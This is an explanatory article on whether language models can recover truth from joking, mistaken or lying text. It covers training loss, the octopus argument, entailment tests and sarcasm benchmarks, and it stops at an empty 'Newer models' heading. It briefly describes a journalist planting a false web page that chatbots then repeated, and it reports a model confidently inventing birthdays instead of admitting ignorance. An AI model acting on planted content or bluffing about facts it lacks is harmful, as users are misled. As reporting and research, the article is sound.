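# Can language models learn the truth from unreliable text?

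## What does a language model learn from text that is joking, mistaken or lying?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and most of what they can state about the world comes from a very large body of human writing, including web pages, books, news reports, forum threads and product reviews. Many of the writers were trying to inform readers. Others were joking, mistaken or lying, and the writers often contradicted one another. Almost nothing in the text shows who was doing which. How much truth a model can recover from this material depends first on what training measures, which is how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true.

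### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as this conditional distribution over next tokens given a context. To write a sentence, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats.

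Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developers run the model over the text, compare each prediction with the token that came next, and adjust the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given and does not yet behave like an assistant.

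Suppose that 100 documents in the training text answer the same question, and that each answer is a single token. Sixty writers give one answer, 25 a second and 15 a third. If the model gives the three answers the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its average loss on them is

−(0.60 log p₁ + 0.25 log p₂ + 0.15 log p₃).

| Probabilities for the three answers | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.94 |
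| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.26 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 2.27 |

The loss is lowest when the model copies the writers' proportions. The formula doesn't refer to the correct answer. If the second answer is true, the bottom row describes the model whose answers are most accurate, yet it has the worst loss in the table. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general reason: cross-entropy loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's and is zero only when the two match. The constant here is 0.94 and comes from the writers' disagreement.

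Real answers span several tokens, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a base model's probabilities are still meaningful for whole answers. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated, it answers about 70% of the questions correctly when its confidence is 70%. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence came close to this without being trained for it. However, *Know When You're Wrong* adds the condition that the training data must represent the task. A question that most writers get wrong fails this condition, and a model that matches what they wrote will be confidently wrong too.

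Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such mistakes imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that the training objective favours because they have high probability in the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely and tested the models of the day on them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions, as one would expect if they had simply become better at predicting what people write. The scores are now out of date, and they never measured truthfulness in general, because over half of the questions were those left after the researchers removed ones that GPT-3 consistently got right. The mechanism remains,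 because pretraining still minimises the same loss.

The public rarely uses base models. Post-training, a later stage that uses examples, human ratings or checkable tasks, turns a base model into an assistant. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), post-training reduces some of the errors that models copy from text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It also makes the model's probabilities match frequencies less closely. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which the paper reprints, the pretrained model was well calibrated, but the model was much less so after reinforcement learning (training by scoring its outputs). Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration across several families of models.

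How often a model gives each answer also depends on a sampling setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software samples answers according to the learned probabilities, so the model in the example would give the second answer a quarter of the time. At lower temperatures the model gives the most probable answer more often, and at zero it always gives the first answer.

### Who is writing, and why

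The floor of 0.94 applies only if the model sees just the question. Suppose that 30 of the 100 documents are medical references, of which 25 give the second answer and five the first. The other 70 are posts on a joke forum, of which 55 give the first answer and 15 the third. A model that can tell the two kinds of document apart should give the second answer a probability of 0.83 in a medical reference and zero in a forum post. This cuts its average loss by almost half, to 0.50, so training pushes the model to learn whatever clues the text contains about its writer.

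Andreas tested this with an imagined encyclopedia written by three kinds of author: some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. He trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, and a simple classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Most of the articles the network generated were also coherent, with 31% consistent with the first kind of author and 33% with the second. The network had learned which claims go together, even though the encyclopedia as a whole was inconsistent. This is a toy example, though, whose authors only list propositions and have no reason to joke or deceive.

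Evidence from real web text supports the same conclusion. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) note that ordinary training treats a meme about Apple's chief executive ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and a biography of him as equivalent samples. They put each document's web address before its text for most of the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model, then asked the same model the same common-knowledge questions under different addresses. It scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous message board with a reputation for offensive content. Addresses had little effect on an ordinarily trained model in a similar test, so such a cue seems to work only if the model has seen it paired with a particular kind of writing. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) adds that a model given the address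 predicts the text better from the start of training, while labels for quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two views of how a model answers a question about vaccine safety. On what the paper calls the classic view, the model gives the most frequent statement in its training text, true or not. The alternative is that the model infers what sort of writer it is imitating, and can continue in the manner of a public health agency or a conspiracy site, depending on the context. Neither continuation is more correct as a prediction, and an accurate imitation of a joke forum includes the jokes. A user's question usually comes with no source attached, so it matters whether a model can also learn which sources deserve weight.

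### Five kinds of unreliable text

False sentences get into the training text for different reasons, and the reasons affect what a model can do about them.

- Random errors are slips, such as a misremembered date or a botched sum. Nothing in the question predicts the mistake, so different writers' mistakes point in different directions.
- A shared misconception is a false belief that many sincere writers hold in the same form. GPT-3's answer in TruthfulQA that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis is one.
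- In a deliberate falsehood the writer knows better and wants the reader to believe it anyway. Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC article of February 2026, describes making one: a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, on the strength of a championship that does not exist.
- Non-literal speech covers irony, satire and fiction. Irony is saying something other than what one means and expecting the reader to notice, sarcasm is irony aimed at a target, and satire is invented or exaggerated reporting meant as criticism or comedy. Fiction leaks too: GPT-3 recommended inviting a suspected vampire home and staking them.
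- Some writers quote a false claim in order to deny it. Fact-checkers do this for a living, and a page of theirs can hold dozens of false statements without asserting any.

Misconceptions, organised lies and popular satire tend to produce coherent errors, which are false statements that agree with one another because they follow a consistent rule or story. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) constructs training texts to compare these with random errors. In one set, each mathematics problem appears twice, once with the right solution and once with a random mistake. In the other, the wrong solution always follows the same false rule. The paper alters Wikipedia paragraphs in a similar way, replacing names with random names of the same type in one version and changing every "France" to "Japan" in the other. On the mathematics problems, a model that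 only reproduced frequencies would assign the right solution a probability of exactly one half in either set, so any departure from one half needs another explanation.

The same sentence can be a joke in one place and a mistake in another. Around 2014, a user of the forum site Reddit jokingly suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, offered the tip as advice. Fortune (2024) quotes the instruction to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Journalists then repeated the line to mock it. 9to5Google later reported that AI Overviews had begun to draw on those articles and was recommending glue again. The wording barely changed as the writer's purpose changed, so a reader has to work out the purpose from the context.

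### Three routes to a false answer

A language model's answer can contain a falsehood because the model learned it in training, read it while answering, or made it up. These falsehoods look alike to someone who sees only the answer.

The model's claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck came from its training text, where the superstition was common, so the model could repeat it without consulting a website. Kalai and colleagues classify such errors as "garbage in, garbage out".

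Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model which matches its training text well will still generate errors, even if every sentence in that text is true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can learn where a date belongs and what dates look like without learning a particular person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This bound applies only to base models. An assistant could in principle admit ignorance, but often doesn't. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues blame the usual tests, most of which award a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

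Retrieval is the last route by which a false claim can reach an answer. AI search products fetch documents when a user asks a question and add them to the model's input, so a false claim can appear in the answer without ever having affected the model's parameters. The glue tip reached users this way, as did the advice to eat rocks, which AI Overviews gave in the same month. Google explained in its *AI Overviews* post that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before, and that almost no serious page covered the question. A satirical article did, and a maker of geological software had republished it on its own site, where it was presumably harder to recognize as satire.

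People often confuse this route with training. Less than 24 hours after Germain put up his hot-dog page, ChatGPT and Google's tools were repeating its claims, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The security writer Schneier (2026) reported the stunt under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but Germain says he aimed at chatbots that search the web for details they lack, and a day is far too short for a page to pass through pretraining. The same weakness can also affect people who are not testing it. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recounts how a real company's fictional website and Google's answers nearly persuaded him that he had missed something major in his reporting for ProPublica.

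Asking the same question before and after a correction appears online helps to distinguish the routes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, did this with several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. This count does not show how often the models made errors, and many of the errors concerned pictures and video. Google and OpenAI also object that the test used developer access, which differs from what ordinary users see. Still, every model that had treated a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real gave a corrected answer once the fact check was online, and in other cases the new answers cited Full Fact's articles, which suggests retrieval. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of the Earth as real. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that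 he was not the mayor. It may have invented that claim or learned it from pages that were accurate before he took office.

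## Can meaning be learned from text whose writers do not always mean what they say?

The glue tip misled people because software presented a joke as advice. A model can recognise a joke only if it has already learned what the words ordinarily mean, and during pretraining it can learn this only from other words. Some linguists and philosophers hold that meaning cannot be learned from text alone, even when every writer is sincere. If they are right, irony and lies are a minor complication. Otherwise, it matters how much insincere writing a body of text can contain before a reader can no longer learn what the words mean.

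### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn what the text means. They call any observable piece of language a form, such as ink on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between forms and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as working out the intent behind an expression. An intent concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. An intent is not the same as a fact, because speakers can be mistaken or dishonest.

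The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something that is not language.
2. A language model's training data contains only forms.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information to reconstruct the relation, however many of them there are.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning from its training data.

Bender and Koller use a thought experiment to argue that form alone is not enough to learn meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks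 of it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to in similar exchanges. A finds the reply meaningful, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus has nothing useful to offer her.

They also imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without ever seeing a program run. They argue that it would be absurd to ask this model what a program outputs, because the code doesn't include information on how to execute it. However, they concede that some of the code consists of unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to recognise these tests could pick up some of the meaning. Ordinary prose has loose equivalents, such as a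 recipe on a forum followed by a dozen reports of how the dish came out.

The prediction about the bear has not held up well. When Bender and Koller put A's plea to GPT-2 in December 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas current chatbots give usable advice. The chatbots' success doesn't refute the argument as stated, because Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form, and today's assistants have usually also learned from images and human ratings. It does weaken their answer to people who point to the quantity of text. They argued that speakers always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, but a learner that finds general rules doesn't need to memorise them.

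### Meaning without contact with the world

Some critics reject the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus story assumes that what a word refers to determines what it means. On their view, much of a concept's meaning is its relations to other concepts, or its conceptual role. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of words whose meaning nobody learned by looking at the thing itself, and notes that text is a good source for relations between concepts. If this is right, to tell whether a model has meanings, one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other rather than look at its training data.

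Theories that explain meaning through relations within language must still connect language to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), which is sympathetic to such theories, accepts that even one based on inference needs sentences like "this is a cat", said in the presence of a cat, to connect language with perception and action.

Others accept that words must refer to things but deny that each speaker needs contact with them. People can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has used his name for more than a century. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the strings in a model's training text have similar histories, which may be enough for the model's words to refer. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that borrowing a reference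 requires an intention. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as other speakers do, and it is doubtful that a model intends anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces a similar requirement to Hilary Putnam, and adds that even a model whose words did refer might have no intention to assert, persuade or deceive.

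Researchers have not settled this question. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. But sorting reliable statements from unreliable ones does not require full understanding. A reader who can tell which sentences imply or contradict others can notice when two writers disagree or one writer is inconsistent. Researchers can study mathematically whether text alone contains enough information to identify these relations.

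### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, showed that such relations can be detected in the probabilities of texts if writers follow certain principles of communication.

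The principles come from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who held that speakers cooperate and that listeners rely on this. His maxims tell a speaker to be truthful and relevant, to give as much information as the purpose requires but no more, and to be clear and brief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standing objection that speakers often have other goals.

Suppose, as a simple case, that each writer picks sentences at random from those they believe. A writer who believes n sentences will write any one of them, followed by any other or by the same one again, with probability 1/n². Every writer who believes x therefore adds 1/n² to the total for the text "x, then x again", but only those who also believe y add 1/n² to the total for "x, then y". The two totals are equal only if everyone who believes x also believes y. If the writers between them hold every possible set of consistent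 beliefs, this means that x entails y.

Real people don't choose at random, and they seldom repeat themselves. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore define a Gricean speaker, who weighs how much a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of producing it. After saying x, the speaker says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(y | x) − c(y)),

where I(y | x) is the information y adds for a listener who has already taken in x, c(y) is the cost of y, which grows with its length, and α is a positive number that sets how much the speaker cares about informing people. Write p(x, y) for the probability that a text starts with x followed by y, and p(x, stop) for the probability that it consists of x alone. The test is then

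p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop).

It follows in three steps.

- For any one speaker, dividing the chance of going on to y by the chance of stopping gives exp(α · I(y | x) − c(y) + c(stop)), because stopping adds no information.
- If x entails y, a listener who has heard x learns nothing from y. The information term is zero for every speaker, whatever they believe, so the ratio for the whole body of text is exp(c(stop) − c(y)).
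- Nobody can observe the costs directly, but every sentence entails itself. Saying y twice therefore produces exactly the same ratio, and it can be measured from the text.

In words, x entails y if y is as redundant after x as y is after y. The table applies this test to invented counts for a large collection of short texts about pets.

| First sentence, then second | Texts with both / texts with the first alone | Second sentence twice / second alone | Equal? |
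|---|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats", "I have a cat" | 5 / 500 = 0.010 | 3 / 300 = 0.010 | Yes |
| "I have a cat", "I have two cats" | 30 / 300 = 0.100 | 4 / 500 = 0.008 | No |
| "I have two cats", "I don't have a cat" | 0 / 500 = 0 | 2 / 250 = 0.008 | No |

The test identifies the correct direction of entailment without any information about cats. The 2022 proof was meant to show that the equation holds if and only if x entails y, but according to a later erratum, it can also hold without entailment for some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other. When x does not entail y, some speakers find y informative and others think it false, and these effects can offset each other.

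Counting sentences would also take too much text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that the test needs about 10 billion training sentences to work for four-word sentences, roughly the number in GPT-3's training data, and ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A language model might need less text because it can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen. They doubted this would work, because people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, so training hardly penalises a model for misjudging how likely that is. In their own experiment, which used a toy language with seven utterances and three possible worlds, a simple statistical model did distinguish pairs where one utterance entails the other from the remaining pairs.

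This counts against the claim that linguistic form carries no usable information about meaning, because what people choose to write depends on what the sentences mean. It does not connect words to the things they refer to, such as "cat" to actual cats.

### What real writers do

Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) ran the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The test used standard collections of English sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. Each pair's score is the logarithm of the left side of the equation minus the logarithm of the right. It should be close to zero for entailed pairs and higher for the others.

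The score distinguished the pairs with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. However, it did so in the wrong direction. Entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the theory allows, and got the higher scores. On the general collections, models that predicted text better also separated the pairs better under this reversed test. The reversed test also became more accurate during training in a model whose intermediate versions are public. The original direction worked better only for some constructions, such as "I saw James" followed by "I saw James or Olivia".

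The likely reason is that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. After checking by hand, they found rates from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They conservatively estimate that a Gricean speaker would produce such a sentence at most about once in 22,000. Around 44% were repetitions, as when a restaurant reviewer complains of a lemon in the beer and adds "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

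Explanations are a more plausible cause of the test's reversal than repetition. A writer who has given the reasons can state the conclusion with little extra effort for the reader, so a sentence that follows from the previous ones becomes more likely. Repetition doesn't seem to be the cause. If writers repeat themselves in case a reader misses something, a modified test that states the first sentence several times should restore the original direction, but it didn't. The account based on explanations is incomplete because it doesn't fully predict which constructions should behave differently. The models may also systematically misjudge the relevant probabilities.

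The models had learned something about entailment from text, but a reader who assumed that people never repeat themselves would have interpreted the scores backwards and done worse than chance on the general collections. Recovering meaning from a text depends on having a correct picture of its writers. Lies and irony are a harder case, because the speakers in the 2022 proof always try to convey what they believe.

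### Why lies depend on sincere speech

Honest mistakes don't damage the proof, because it requires only that writers say what they believe. The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson give reasons to think that a moderate amount of insincerity does little damage either.

Lewis asked what makes it true that a group of people speaks one language rather than another, given that any sound could have meant anything. His answer was a convention of truthfulness and trust. People are truthful in a language if they utter a sentence only when they believe what it means in that language, and trusting if they believe what others' sentences mean in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions for this convention as everyone being truthful and trusting, everyone believing that the others are, and this belief giving each person a reason to continue. On this account, "It's raining"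 means that it is raining because people mostly say it when they think it is raining and mostly believe it when they hear it.

Taken literally, "everyone" would rule out any community with a liar in it. *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks, 2008) restates the account with the word "ordinarily", so that a member who utters the sentence ordinarily believes it, and a member who hears it ordinarily comes to believe it. The account then allows exceptions, which themselves depend on the rule. A liar who says that it's raining wants the listener to believe it, which works only if the listener expects people who say so to believe it themselves. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour relies on the listener knowing the usual meaning and seeing that it can't be the intended one. If most people used the phrase for downpours, that would be its usual meaning.

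Davidson approached the question from the listener's side by imagining a radical interpreter, who has to make sense of a speaker without knowing anything about the speaker's language. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) explains that the interpreter begins by finding out which sentences the speaker holds true in which circumstances. The interpreter does not yet know what the speaker believes or what the sentences mean. If a speaker holds "Es regnet" true whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that the sun is shining, in which case the speaker is wrong every time. The interpreter can get started only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. This assumption, called the principle of charity, is a condition for interpreting anyone at all, not a form of generosity. The interpreter can identify a particular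 statement as an error, a lie or a joke only against a background of agreement.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle of charity into coherence and correspondence. Coherence means finding the speaker's beliefs logically consistent. Correspondence means assuming that the speaker responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter does. A base model trained only on text is in a worse position than Davidson's interpreter, because it can't see whether it is raining when somebody writes "Es regnet". It can only check whether the sentence coheres with other sentences.

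Neither theory says how much sincerity is enough. Both also concern what people believe, and sincere people can share a false belief.

### Two imagined bodies of text

Suppose that a tenth of the sentences in a large body of text are ironic, and that what comes after them shows it. In 1,000 texts that open with "Lovely weather today", 900 writers mean it and 100 are standing in the rain. Complaints about the wet, such as ruined shoes or a cancelled picnic, follow 80% of the ironic openings and 2% of the sincere ones. Before the second sentence, the probability that the remark was ironic is 10%. After one complaint it is

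(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.82,

and after a second complaint, if the complaints are independent of each other once the writer's attitude is fixed, it is over 99%.

Training rewards a model for recognising irony, just as it rewards telling a joke forum from a medical reference. A model that has inferred irony from the first complaint gives the second a probability of 0.66, instead of the average of 0.098. Such a model could learn the ordinary meaning of "lovely" from the sincere majority, learn that the word also has an ironic use, and identify the intended sense of most individual remarks. The exact equation for entailment assumes a single kind of speaker, so it would no longer hold for the mixture. But Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a more general result for any speaker whose choice of sentences depends on what they mean. If the kind of speaker is known, an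 ideal model's probabilities determine any relation of meaning, as long as every relevant difference in meaning changes the probability of some text. The mixture can meet this condition, although the proof gives no method for extracting the answer. How often real models recognise irony has to be measured.

If the ironic writers left no sign of their irony, the model could still learn the ordinary meaning, because nine writers in ten use it. Its best estimate for any particular remark would be a 10% chance of irony.

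Now suppose instead that every writer always states the opposite of what they believe. A writer who thinks it rained, and who took an umbrella, writes that it stayed dry and that the umbrella stayed at home. The text is perfectly orderly. Rain and umbrellas still go together, and a model could predict such writing as well as it predicts ours. The relations of entailment are also still there, but they run backwards:

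| Cats the writer believes John has | What a sincere writer would say | What a writer of opposites would say |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither sentence | "At least one" and "at least two" |
| One | "At least one" | "At least two" |
| Two or more | "At least one" and "at least two" | Neither sentence |

Any writer of opposites who would say that John has at least one cat would also say that he has at least two, so according to the test, "at least one" would entail "at least two". Likewise, "and" would behave like "or" in ordinary English, because a writer would say "Ann and Bob came" whenever they believed that one or both had stayed away.

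Text from people who always say the opposite of what they believe could equally well come from sincere people whose language is English with its meanings reversed. Both explanations give every text the same probability, so no amount of text can show which is correct. Lewis would say there is nothing to decide, because these people are truthful and trusting in the reversed language and nobody is lying. A charitable interpreter who could see the weather would translate "It's raining" as "It's dry" and find the writers reliable. A model trained only on this text would have learned their language correctly, but it would mislead anyone who read its answers as ordinary English.

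This is a small version of the octopus problem, since the text fits two different relations to the world. But the reader is missing only the fact that these writers reverse everything. A reader who learned this from outside the text could correct all of it at once, and a few sentences paired with photographs would be enough to show it. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from form combined with such data.

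A model could learn far less about what writers believe if they reversed their statements at random than if they always reversed them. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely. An honest answer carries one bit of information about the writer's belief, and so does an answer that is always reversed, once the reader knows the rule. If a tenth of the answers are reversed at random, with nothing to show which, each carries about 0.53 bits. If half are, each carries none, and reading more of them doesn't help.

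## Do models recognise sarcasm, irony and satire?

To understand "Lovely weather" said in a downpour, a listener has to notice that the words don't fit the situation and then infer the speaker's attitude. The mismatch isn't enough by itself, because someone in a windowless office might say the same words without knowing it's raining, and a hotel owner might say them over the phone to deceive a guest who is thinking of cancelling. Only the ironic speaker wants the listener to notice the mismatch. A model that can't tell these speakers apart will misjudge what they believe about the weather.

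### Echo and pretence

Linguists have two main accounts of what an ironic speaker does, and Deirdre Wilson compared them in a 2006 article, *The pragmatics of verbal irony: Echo or pretence?* On the echo account, which Wilson developed with Dan Sperber, the speaker repeats a thought that someone else has had, or that people generally hope is true, and shows that they think little of it. Said during a storm, "Lovely weather" might echo the morning's forecast. This account explains why ironic praise is easier to understand than ironic criticism. People hope for good weather, so praising a storm makes sense, but "What dreadful weather" on a sunny day is puzzling unless somebody had predicted rain.

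The pretence account of irony holds that the speaker pretends to be someone who would say the words sincerely, and expects the audience to recognise the pretence. This fits satire particularly well. The Onion, an American satirical publication, for example, writes its stories in the voice of an ordinary newspaper.

To recognise irony, a reader has to know either what people said or hoped for (if irony is an echo) or what sort of person would say such a thing seriously (if it is a pretence). Written text contains plenty of evidence about both, so a language model could in principle learn to recognise irony on either account.

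Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, turned the idea of a mismatch into a calculation. They count a text u as sarcastic if

sign of M(u) ≠ sign of E(C(u)),

where M(u) is how positive the words are when taken literally, on a scale from −1 to 1, C(u) is the situation in which someone would probably write them, and E is how positive people would normally feel in that situation. Values within 0.05 of zero count as neutral. For "I love being yelled at in meetings", M might be 0.9 and E might be −0.8, so the signs differ. Inoshita and Mizuno had a language model estimate each quantity separately, along with a score for whether the writer seems to intend sarcasm, and combined the results with a simple statistical formula. Their system worked best with both the mismatch and the intention score.

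The formula needs the intention score because the mismatch alone would also pick out the mistaken office worker and the hotel owner. The formula is also too narrow for some jokes. *Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a speaker who admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit and has therefore bought all his merchandise. No word in this joke means its opposite. A reader has to know who Guevara was and see that buying the merchandise undermines the admiration.

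### What a model can learn from the replies

Replies to a post can reveal that it was ironic. If someone on a forum sincerely writes that a vacuum cleaner changed their life, other users ask which one and what it cost. If the remark was sarcastic, they are more likely to share stories of their own broken appliances. Reddit users sometimes add "/s" to mark sarcasm, and people whose jokes fall flat often explain them. A model that can tell whether a post is sarcastic will better predict what follows, without anyone having labelled the post as sarcastic.

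During training, however, a model gains little from recognising a joke if nobody replies to it and nothing later on the page depends on it. Some people also miss the joke and reply in earnest, and the model learns to predict their replies too. Most tests of sarcasm show the model only the post, without the replies that would have revealed whether it was sarcastic.

The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models may recognise subtle sarcasm because they have seen so many examples in training. The results it reviews are mixed. In one study, GPT-4 was roughly as good as people at judging sentiment, emotional intensity and political stance, but had trouble with sarcasm.

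### Tests up to 2025

Much of the earlier research used tweets. The organisers of SemEval-2018, a competition in which research teams worked on the same data, gathered English tweets with hashtags such as #irony and #sarcasm, removed the hashtags and had readers label the tweets as ironic or not. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) uses a version with 4,618 posts, of which 48.1% are ironic. A program that always answered "not ironic" would be right about 52% of the time.

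*Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports irony detection results for a GPT model and a Gemini model with several kinds of prompt.

| Model and prompt | Non-ironic posts identified | Ironic posts identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, plain question | 67% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT, with several examples | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| GPT, with step-by-step reasoning | 47% | 87% | 67% |
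| Gemini, plain question | 6% | 99% | 54% |
| Gemini, with step-by-step reasoning | 37% | 88% | 63% |

The Gemini model called nearly everything ironic when asked a plain question, so its 99% score is almost useless as a measure of its ability to recognise irony. The GPT model did worse when it reasoned step by step, because it then called more than half of the sincere posts ironic. One plausible explanation is that a model asked whether a short post might be ironic can nearly always think of a situation in which it would be.

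Two other collections tried to improve on this design. For iSarcasm (2020), Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy asked Twitter users for sarcastic and sincere tweets they had written, so the labels came from the writers, who knew what they had meant. SarcasmBench (2024) compared large language models with smaller pretrained models at detecting sarcasm in text.

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by asking models to identify the type of sarcasm. Four people sorted 690 lines from a collection of short dialogues into seven types of sarcasm and a category for lines that aren't sarcastic. They kept any label that at least three of them chose, and discussed the remaining lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the five models, at 57%, when prompted to reason step by step. The table compares its accuracy on some of the categories with the agreement among people.

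| Category | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sarcastic | | 91% | 95% |
| Self-deprecating | "Oh yeah, I'm a genius — I only failed twice!" | 26% | 87% |
| Deadpan | "That's just the best news I've heard all day." | 33% | 55% |
| Polite | "Wow, what an interesting outfit you've chosen." | 10% | 57% |
| Brooding | "Sure, I'd love to stay late again — who needs weekends?" | 6% | 39% |

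These figures understate how often the model noticed sarcasm, because it also lost the point when it chose the wrong type. Unsure models often answered "deadpan" or "not sarcastic". Still, people did much better on the same task, especially with self-deprecating remarks. The models also labelled some non-sarcastic remarks as sarcastic. In one scene, a character asks whether his friend's girlfriend has taken the dog down "Liars' Lane", then explains that this is a lane frequented by liars like his friend. The annotators read the explanation as playful and not sarcastic, but every model called it obnoxious sarcasm.

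The Guevara joke comes from a collection of more than 1,200 examples in English, Mandarin, Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean. Wang and colleagues call this material "nonsense with depth", meaning absurd remarks with a hidden point, and tested whether models could distinguish it from proverbs, quotations and plain nonsense. DeepSeek-V3 did so with 82% accuracy. Models also had to pick the right explanation of a joke from five options. Adding "none of the above" as an extra option sharply reduced every model's accuracy, and the best score was 27%. Part of the drop may come from the "none of the above" option itself, which is awkward in any multiple-choice test. Most of the models were also small or cheap for their time, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

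Satire seems easier to detect, at least from its style. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, trained small classifiers on 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half of them satire and half misleading or manipulated content. A model with only 33 million parameters told the two apart with 88% accuracy. They also cite an older system that did about as well on satirical articles by using hand-picked features such as absurdity, slang and punctuation. A classifier can therefore recognise much satire without understanding the joke. Each Reddit forum has its own subjects and style of title, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising the forum. Such cues would help little when someone copies a satirical story to an ordinary website.

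### Newer models

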